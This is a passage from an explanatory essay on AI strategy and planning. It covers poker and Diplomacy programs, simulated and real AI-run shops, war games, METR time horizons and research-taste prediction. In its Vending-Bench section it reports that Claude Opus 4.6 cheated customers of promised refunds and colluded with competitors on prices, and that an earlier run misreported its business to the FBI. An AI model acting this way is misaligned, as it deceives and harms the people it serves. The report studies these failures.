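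Nobody has to show the program a good bluff or grade one, because the rules determine the reward and each player's opponent improves as the player does. The program also controls both sides, so it can calculate what the actions it didn't take would have earned, which the union can't do for the 15 plans it leaves unused.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University applied this method to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes their program, Libratus. It first grouped similar hands and bets to make a smaller game, then played that game against itself to produce a rough overall strategy. During a match, it used search to work out a finer strategy for the later part of each hand.

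In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker and competed for shares of $200,000. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes) and beat each of the four individually. Search made it much stronger. Against the best earlier poker program, the rough strategy alone lost by 0.008 big blinds per hand, a margin too small to distinguish from a tie, while the version with search won by 0.063.

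The professionals did help Libratus in one way, by exposing gaps in its strategy. Each night it identified the bet sizes they had used most and calculated its own responses to those its strategy didn't cover.

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm tested a program called Pluribus in six-player games. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses, and regret minimisation may not find one. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus still won. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, it gained an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies averaged 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Both margins are only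 about twice their standard errors, even after a statistical technique had removed much of the luck. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on poker-playing language models, notes that one top professional finished roughly even with Pluribus.

Pluribus's self-play training would have cost about $144 in rented computing. Poker players traditionally consider it a mistake to end one betting round with a call and then open the next with a bet, but the training led Pluribus to do this far more often than professionals do. A reward based on expert ratings would have discouraged this play. The result supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a system rewarded for results can discover strategies that human raters would reject.

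### When players can cooperate

Suppose a developer trains a thousand copies of a driving program together on simulated roads. The copies avoid crashes if they all keep to the same side, and they happen to settle on the right. This is an equilibrium, because no copy could do better by switching sides alone. Driving on the left would be an equilibrium too, and nothing in the simulation shows which one people use. If the developer puts a copy on a British road, it will drive into oncoming traffic, and further training with the other copies won't help.

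Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because each player's strategy can't lose on average even if the two players learn different equilibria. Six-player poker seems to have enough direct conflict, and little enough cooperation, for self-play to succeed without that guarantee.

The board game Diplomacy depends much more on cooperation than poker does. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War, and each tries to capture a majority of the 34 "supply centers". They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Attacks often need support from a neighbour, so players form alliances, but only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

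In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player variant, where France fights Austria and cooperation is useless. After an adjustment for luck, its average score was 78%, compared with 50% for an even match.

An even share of the score in seven-player Diplomacy is 14.3%. A single DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of an early program that had learned from human games, but only 11.0% among six copies of a stronger one called SearchBot. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. Two versions of DORA trained from different random starting points were also poor partners, with a lone copy of one scoring 3.2% or 7.5% among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so two allies who expect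 different attacks get no benefit from their alliance.

DORA also shows that a superhuman program can still have serious weaknesses. A second program, trained only to exploit it, won about 86% of their games in the two-player variant, even against the version of DORA that was hardest to exploit. People also learned to beat AI systems that had defeated top players in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this was possible because the methods used to train those systems don't guarantee an equilibrium. A strategy that beats new opponents may therefore fail against opponents who face it repeatedly.

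### Adding a model of human play

A developer can fix the driving program by showing it how people drive. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues did the equivalent for Diplomacy. They first trained a model to imitate human players. They then had a new program, Diplodocus, learn by self-play, but penalised it for moving away from the imitation model. It tries to maximise

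expected value − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues also used. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The best strategy then has a simple form:

probability of an action ∝ human probability × exp(value ÷ λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The table applies the formula to three invented moves, where the value is the share of the final score that the program expects.

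| Move | How often people play it | Expected score | Program's probability if λ = 0.1 | Program's probability if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.20 | 47% | 0.2% |
| B | 39% | 0.25 | 51% | 21% |
| C | 1% | 0.30 | 2% | 79% |

With the larger λ, the program favors the better of the two moves that people often play. With the smaller λ, it usually plays the move it rates highest, even though people almost never play it.

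Diplodocus also used the formula to predict the other players. It gave them a range of values for λ, to allow for some staying close to human habits and others playing more nearly optimally. Except on the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at the bottom of that range, so it could predict ordinary human behaviour in others without being limited to ordinary human moves itself.

The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The person in second place averaged 25%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

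The standard errors for Diplodocus were about 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that it is better than the best people. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and a version of it as the program they would most like as an ally.

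This complicates the idea of a human-data ceiling. Diplodocus needed human data, but mainly to learn what its partners and rivals would do. Its reward still came from the game's score. A system that uses people's behaviour this way can surpass them, just as a driver can keep to the same side of the road as everyone else and still drive better than they do.

### Cicero's tactics and its messages

Diplodocus couldn't send messages, and negotiation is the main attraction of Diplomacy. Meta's program Cicero plays the full game. It uses the conversation to infer what other players intend, plans its moves, and has a language model write messages that fit the plan. According to Meta AI, Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 against 82 people, and sent an average of 130 messages per game. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of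 participants who had played more than one game. These results are strong, but they don't show that Cicero is better than the best players.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to find out how much the messages mattered. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if it had only been as good as the people. For every country, Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than the people who played that country.

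To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before players began talking. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in only 10.9% of its own. In a further 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, an effect that could have been zero. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics.

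Distrust of machines may explain part of the difference in persuasion. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs, and they became good at identifying them. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero seemed to break its commitments less often than people did. The games also allowed only ten minutes per turn. Cicero's language model dates from 2022, and newer models have out-argued elite debaters, so the study is weak evidence about how well current AI could negotiate. It does show that a program can win at Diplomacy without being very persuasive.

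### Language models in strategy games

Libratus and Diplodocus can do nothing except play their games. Researchers have more recently tested whether general language models can play them too.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. The models had no special training for Diplomacy, and they made errors in 6% to 14% of their orders. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, by 3.1 points when no one could send messages. When players could send messages, the lead was 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Because the opponents were weak machines, these results can't show whether either model plays as well as a good human player.

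*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that CFR+, a regret-minimising program, consistently beat every language model tested in two simplified forms of poker. The models included GPT-4o and o4-mini, which were already old. GPT-4o won chips from two other poker programs but lost to a third, so it could sometimes take advantage of weaker play.

Language models may play poker poorly partly because they learned from people. Equilibrium play requires mixing actions in exact proportions, and human players rarely do that or write the proportions down. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can write fluent and accurate poker commentary and still get the frequencies wrong. The paper describes training models on the output of a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. This reduced the average distance between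 the models' strategies and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. If the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, a model that bets 70% and checks 30% is at a distance of 0.2. The improvement supports the idea that learning from people was part of the problem, since the models needed a better source than human examples.

*SpinGPT* reported that even the best language models couldn't play poker competently from instructions alone. A year later, *PokerSkill* (2026) claimed expert-level play from general language models given written rules for applying their poker knowledge, with no further training and no solver. Even if this claim holds up, it wouldn't show that models can reach that level from human knowledge alone, because their training text included the published output of solvers. Once self-play has found a good strategy and people have written about it, later models can learn it by imitation.

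Self-play may also improve a language model outside the game. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes models that played two-player zero-sum text games against themselves and then did better on reasoning tests. Training against a fixed opponent didn't work, apparently because the opponent stopped providing new challenges. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play mostly teaches tricks specific to each game. It gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning would apply elsewhere, and reports gains in mathematics, code and general reasoning. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to artificially generated games, which could supply far more variety.

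Stojanovski and colleagues found similar gains when their model became better at algebra after practising games. But answers in mathematics and code can be checked automatically, so improvement there is transfer from one checkable field to another. A model might learn from poker to consider what an opponent is hiding, which could help it advise the union. Negotiators could test this with the same blind comparison of plans that would be used for transfer from mathematics.

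### What the union's dispute lacks

Poker programs depend on four things that a real dispute doesn't provide. The first is a complete set of rules. An opponent of Libratus may make an unusual bet, but the rules define every legal bet in advance. In a labour dispute, an employer might hire agency workers, go to court or sell the factory, and the union's model can't train against a move that nobody put into the simulation.

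Self-play also needs a simulator that gives the exact result of each action. In Ann and Ben's game, a called bluff always loses two chips. Nobody can calculate as precisely how a third week of strikes would affect an employer's order book or the members' resolve. It is also unclear how to score the outcome, since the members want different things.

Repeated practice is easy only in games. Pluribus needed 10,000 hands to show a clear profit against professionals, and it had already played far more against itself. A union that negotiates once a year won't get that many results. Simulated businesses and war games allow more practice, but only under rules their designers wrote.

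Pay talks aren't zero-sum either. A long strike hurts both sides, and many settlements would leave both better off than a strike. Which one they reach depends partly on shared expectations, such as what similar firms have paid. Two copies of a negotiating program might learn that an opening offer of 1% signals a willingness to settle at 4%. A human negotiator might take the same offer as an insult and walk out.

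The fix that worked in Diplomacy requires records of how people behave. Meta had more than 40,000 online games, all played under the same rules and with every move recorded. Records of pay negotiations are much harder to compare, and the most important conversations usually take place in private. A language model is trained on much writing about how people bargain, so it might be a reasonable substitute for the imitation model. But the simulated listeners used to train persuasive models were often too agreeable, and a simulated employer with the same fault would teach the union to expect easy concessions.

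### Skills that once seemed human

On a more optimistic reading of this history, people who now say that real strategy requires human insight could be repeating an old mistake. People once thought that games with hidden information would be hard for machine learning, and bluffing seemed a peculiarly human skill, as GeekWire recalled in its report on Libratus. But Ann can use arithmetic to work out what proportion of her low cards to bluff with, without reading Ben's face or understanding his fears. Programs later learned to choose allies and time their attacks well enough to win at Diplomacy.

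Brown and Sandholm expect their methods to be useful beyond games. They mention business strategy, negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications, all of which involve hidden information. They own shares in two companies that hold exclusive licences to their earlier game-solving code, so they have a financial interest in such uses.

These successes weaken any argument that machines can't handle deception or alliances. They are less helpful in predicting when machines will master a field without a simulator, because each came in a game whose rules a computer could run exactly. The union would need to know how accurate a simulated employer must be before practising against it helps. A rough simulation might be enough to reveal that a plan fails if the employer refuses the first demand, but predicting whether this employer will give in during the second week would take a much more accurate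 one.

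## Strategy and planning over months, where outcomes are few

Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out a series of connected actions towards a goal that takes weeks, months or years to reach. A union that starts preparing in January for a settlement in June has to build a strike fund, survey its members, choose its demands and change course whenever the employer surprises it. A developer could try to train a model on such campaigns by rewarding good settlements, but there are few settlements to learn from, and each follows from thousands of decisions.

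### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose one type of plan succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. If a developer tries each type n times, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ n)

The five-point difference equals two standard errors when n is about 800, so the comparison needs about 1,600 runs in total.

| Length of one run | Time needed, one run at a time | Time needed, 100 runs at a time |
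|---|---|---|
| An hour | 67 days | 16 hours |
| A month | 133 years | 16 months |
| A year | 1,600 years | 16 years |

A developer can get the results of hour-long computer tasks overnight. Year-long plans would take a year to test even with 1,600 simultaneous runs, and 1,600 similar organisations would have to follow untested plans.

Real runs also disturb one another. If one union wins a 6% rise, other unions will cite it, and employers who have met a plan several times will prepare for it. The 800th run therefore doesn't test quite the same thing as the first. Runs in the same year share luck too, because a recession weakens strikes everywhere. If shared luck gives the results of one type of plan a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, 800 runs carry only as much information about its average success as

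800 ÷ (1 + 799 × 0.01) ≈ 89

independent runs. Some of this luck cancels out if it affects both types of plan equally, but then the comparison shows only which type works better in that kind of year.

### Dividing the credit among decisions

DeepSeek's training method gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If a union wins its campaign, a clumsy press release in February gets as much credit as a well-timed offer in May. It would take a large number of campaigns for clumsy press releases to turn up noticeably more often in the failures.

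Suppose a campaign involves 1,000 decisions, and luck moves the value of the settlement by about £1,000 at each one. The combined luck has a standard deviation of £1,000 × √1,000, or about £31,600. A developer would need about 8,000 campaigns that included a particular decision and 8,000 that didn't to find out, at two standard errors, whether that decision adds £1,000. If the developer could measure the decision's effect without the luck from the other 999, eight of each would be enough. The number of campaigns needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions, although the same campaigns can provide evidence about many decisions at once.

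In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman described a worse case, in which each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, so the chance of any useful reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1% risk per step, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without reaching a dead end. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but the union can't do that after insulting the employer.

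A second model can help assign credit to individual actions by predicting the final result at each stage. If it puts the chance of a good settlement at 40% before an offer and 55% after, the planner immediately receives a reward of 0.15 for the offer. Game-playing programs learn from predictions like these. But the predictor has to estimate how an action changes the outcome, and AI forecasters have been weaker on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. If the predictor overestimates how much threats help, the planner will learn to make them.

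### Simulated shops and a real one

A developer can run a simulated business through a year in hours and restart it as often as they like. *Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. A model starts with $500 and a machine, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Each task is easy on its own, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can keep making sensible decisions over thousands of steps.

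Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human player. The human result comes from one person who played once, for about five hours, so it is weak evidence of how well a good shopkeeper would do. Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, it treated the business as closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Such breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

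In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of business and includes suppliers who may overcharge. It has no human baseline, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and agreed on prices with competitors. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and the simulated customers couldn't complain to anyone. A system that practised in this simulation would learn to cheat, which is probably a bad strategy for a shop that needs its customers to return.

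Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the experiment into its San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with losses became rare. No person ran the same shop for comparison, and the customers were mostly AI company staff who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. The improvement is evidence that models got better at running a small business, but Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, and with only a handful of shops, it is unclear which change mattered.

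### War games

War games add an opponent, but it is harder to judge who played well. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon. No people played, so the study can't show whether human leaders would have done better. A model may also use nuclear weapons more freely when it recognises that the crisis is a game.

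*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did include people. It compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The teams behaved similarly overall, but the models chose some actions at different rates and could be more aggressive. The models are now old. More importantly, the study measured how closely they resembled experts, and a strategist who surpassed the experts would also differ from them. Neither experiment had a way to determine whether an unusual choice was excellent or bad.

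### Milestones and learning on the job

A developer can also reward milestones, such as a completed survey of union members or a strike fund of a certain size. Milestones arrive sooner than a settlement, and each depends on fewer decisions, so it is easier to tell which decisions helped. Barak and Edelman point out that engineers do something similar when they test a bridge's stability before building it. Milestones work well where people already understand what leads to success, but badly where a strategy requires early sacrifices. For example, a company may sell at a loss to win market share. Training on monthly profits would discourage that strategy even where it would raise profits in the long run.

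Deployed agents could eventually supply many real outcomes. Barak and Edelman doubted that learning on the job would matter much, because a worker reads only about 2 million tokens a year and a model trains on about a trillion. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to match the model (they say five million). But a million copies of one model could together read that much in six months. If those copies ran shops or sales campaigns, their developer could compare far more results than any human manager sees in a career.

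Businesses would have to let the developer assign strategies at random, though, or the results would mislead in the same way as records of strikes that unions expected to win. Large numbers of agents also don't solve the problem of shared luck. They could provide excellent evidence about common decisions, such as pricing sandwiches, but almost none about rare ones, such as ending a war.

### What METR's time horizons show

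The remaining way round is to train on short tasks and hope that the skill extends to long ones. The best-known evidence on this is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve of this kind to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

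With a larger k, the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. If a model has a 16-hour horizon and k is 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 33% chance on a 32-hour one. The model may finish much faster than a person would.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on an older set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, and METR considers longer measurements with those tasks unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at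 tasks that require judgment than at coding.

According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours inferred estimates of 30 to 40 hours for the newest models from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. These estimates are extrapolated from general ability, so they are weaker evidence than results on tasks of that length.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to better human experts, but this remains untested. A straight line on METR's chart also doesn't mean that each doubling was equally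 difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What the horizons leave out

Most of the tasks behind these horizons involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut work. This bias probably grows with task length, because longer projects involve more decisions about what the goal should be, which are the hardest to put into a benchmark.

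Companies' own records give a less flattering picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives the following rough horizons:

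| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success, compared with about every three months in METR's January estimate, but it hardly changed at 80%. The 80% values lie well outside the range of the two groups of tasks, so they could easily be wrong. However, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He estimates that benchmark-based figures are 33 and 41 times as long.

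Some of that gap comes from measuring task length by different people's working times. METR's human testers were skilled but new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's testers more than two hours. But the gap is too large for a difference in speed to explain all of it.

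Both measures also count hours of work, but strategy takes calendar time. Preparing for the union's June settlement might take its officials 200 hours, spread over five months in which members lose patience and the employer finds new customers. A 200-hour horizon on software tasks would show that a model can keep a complex project in order, but not that it can judge when to wait.

### Whether extra intelligence helps in the long run

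Barak and Edelman accept that AI may surpass people in many fields, and may even become able to make and carry out plans lasting years, but they argue that it would gain little from such long plans. Advanced computing greatly improves a weather forecast for the next few days, but a forecast for a day months ahead can do little better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries behave similarly, so past some point a more capable planner can't predict what will happen any better than a sensible one.

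Barak and Edelman add that an AI planner would compete with people who also use AI for engineering, analysis and other work whose results can be judged in the short term. They imagine two firms, one with AI engineers and a human chief executive and the other run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little advantage, if any. The human executive can ask an AI adviser for a recommendation and an explanation, and explanations are usually easier to follow than to discover. Corporate boards would also hesitate to trust a machine whose strategy worked only if they followed it blindly for years.

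Barak and Edelman's evidence from people is Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and mayors 0.6, while doctors scored 1.2. They say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

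That test can't support such a strong conclusion. Its nine-point scale has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the highest possible score is only two standard deviations above the mean. Companies also choose executives partly for their contacts, confidence and willingness to do the job. Executives of larger firms scored higher than those of smaller ones, who averaged 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees. The data suggest that being the cleverest person available isn't enough to become a top executive, but they provide little evidence about a system that differs from every executive by more than executives differ from one another.

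The argument from chaos is stronger, but strategy involves more than long-range prediction. Suppose a factory costs £1 million and will be worth £1.5 million if demand rises and £0.7 million if it doesn't, with equal chances. Building now earns £100,000 on average. Paying £50,000 to reserve the site until demand is clear, then building only if it has risen, earns £200,000 on average, without any better prediction of demand. A planner that is good at finding such options gains most when the future is hard to foresee.

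Short-range advantages also add up. If two businesses start at the same size and one grows 1% a week faster, it will be 68% larger after a year, even if it never looks more than a week ahead. It can also profit from its rival's mistakes as they happen, much as poker programs win without knowing which card comes next. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI system needs only one case in which deep strategy gives it a significant advantage, so they would have to rule out every such case.

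Barak and Edelman could reply that people with good AI tools would find the same options and notice the same mistakes. Chess, which they mention in a footnote, is a discouraging precedent. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone, but there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, appeared. Barak and Edelman presume that the person would now be unnecessary. In a company, unlike in chess, a person may have information the program lacks, such as which customer is about to leave.

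The time people take to approve a decision matters more when conditions change quickly. If an employer's system can revise an offer within a minute, and union officials with equally good advice need two days to agree on a reply, the delay hardly matters in talks that last five months. In a market where prices change every hour, an offer would expire well before a reply that took two days.

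## Research judgment and the choice of what to work on

A research group with ten promising ideas and money to test two is in much the same position as the union. It will never learn how the other eight would have turned out, and it may take years to learn whether the two were worth the money. Research judgment includes choosing between such ideas, deciding what evidence would settle a question, knowing when to abandon an approach and working out what a result means. Execution, which means writing the code and running the experiment, is much easier to check.

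Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company's researchers into six categories and more than 60 tasks. The categories are choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI uses this scheme to sort its own research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Judgment matters most in choosing, designing and analysing, but even someone watching a training run has to decide whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery.

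### Four possible rewards

A developer who wanted to train research judgment could reward experimental results, reviewers' scores, citations or later use.

Experimental results are usually the first evidence of whether a research idea was good. If two methods run on the same benchmark, a program can compare their scores. But if a system tries 150 equally good methods, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring method will look about 8 points better than it is. Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one method is really 5 points better than another and a researcher tests each on 100 examples, about a quarter of the time the better method will score no higher than the other. Benchmark scores also can't show whether the question was worth asking.

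Reviewers can judge a paper's question as well as its answer, but they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers and disagree on 250, each has rejected 125 of the 250 papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would disagree on about 375, so reviewers' decisions do depend partly on the papers themselves.

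Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which depends partly on fashion. Later use, such as other scientists building on a method, is closer to what a developer wants. But it takes the longest to appear, and people can only use ideas they have heard of.

Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in peas, published in 1866, is a hard case for all these rewards. Biologists largely ignored it until 1900. A reward based on citations or later use after ten years would have trained a system to avoid such work, as would ratings from reviewers who shared their colleagues' indifference. Mendel's experiments gave good evidence that his ratios held in peas, but not that they would matter to the whole of biology. A developer could correct the reward with hindsight, but a language model trained on biology textbooks could then earn it by recalling that Mendel was right instead of judging his work.

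### Predicting which idea will work

Predicting experimental results is the simplest part of research judgment to train. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They labelled each pair with the method that won on more benchmarks. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea. It chose the winner 77% of the time, compared with about half the time without the training.

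Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts in language processing, five of whom voted on each of 45 pairs. The system got 29 pairs right, while the experts' majority vote got 22, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen using the answers, the human score rose to 27, two below the system's. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, whereas a researcher choosing a real project might think about it for weeks.

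Even modest accuracy could be useful. If the ideas' quality and the system's estimates both follow normal distributions with a correlation of r, as in the earlier calculation about judges, then

share of pairs ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The system's 64% accuracy on the 45 pairs corresponds to an r of about 0.44. If a laboratory generated 100 ideas and tested only the one the system ranked highest, that idea would on average be 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 86% of them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using much smaller models this way, to shortlist ideas before anyone runs an experiment.

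The system learned from results rather than experts' opinions, so experts' mistakes didn't limit it directly. But it couldn't provide useful explanations for its choices, so a laboratory would have to take them on trust. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to reason before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. The system also only compared ways of reaching a goal that people had already chosen, using existing benchmarks.

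### Ideas that look good on paper

A developer could ask experts to rate ideas instead of running experiments to test them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings predict the quality of the finished work. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an expert's idea or one from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each project took about 100 hours. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished work from 1 to 10.

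| Average score | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people had better ideas. Still, a reward based on the first ratings would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that disappeared once people carried them out.

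Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may have better ideas, but the weakness in the ratings came from the human reviewers. Wen and colleagues' trained system correctly predicted whether a new idea would beat a standard method for 21 of 33 ideas that other researchers had carried out but not published. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most new ideas fail, a system could also do well by always predicting that the standard method will win.

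### Training taste on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the reward. They paired papers from the same field and year, and rewarded a judge model for picking the one with more citations. The training data contained about 720,000 pairs. They then trained a second model to propose follow-up research. For each paper it wrote several ideas, the judge compared every idea with every other, and

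reward for an idea = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

An idea that beat two of its three rivals would therefore earn 0.67.

The most accurate judge improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With 1,000 test pairs, that lead could easily be due to chance. Some smaller models gained far more, but their starting scores are misleading. Tong and colleagues showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. One small model started at 5.3%, probably because its choice often changed with the order, so much of its improvement may have been in consistency.

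The judge learned something general. It was right on 83.1% of pairs of papers published after its training data ended, and it still improved when the researchers matched papers by author and institution. But predicting citations means predicting the scientific community's taste, including its mistakes. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations undervalue papers whose influence comes late.

The evidence about the idea generator is weaker. Three language models preferred its ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of papers. When the researchers used a judge that hadn't learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so about three-quarters of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues' reviewers had also preferred AI ideas before seeing results, so the models' preference can't show that the generator acquired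 taste.

### Agents working without a score

Research agents now both choose what to try and carry it out. Kirgis and colleagues tested them on the main questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented processors. The papers' authors then reviewed the results.

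The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

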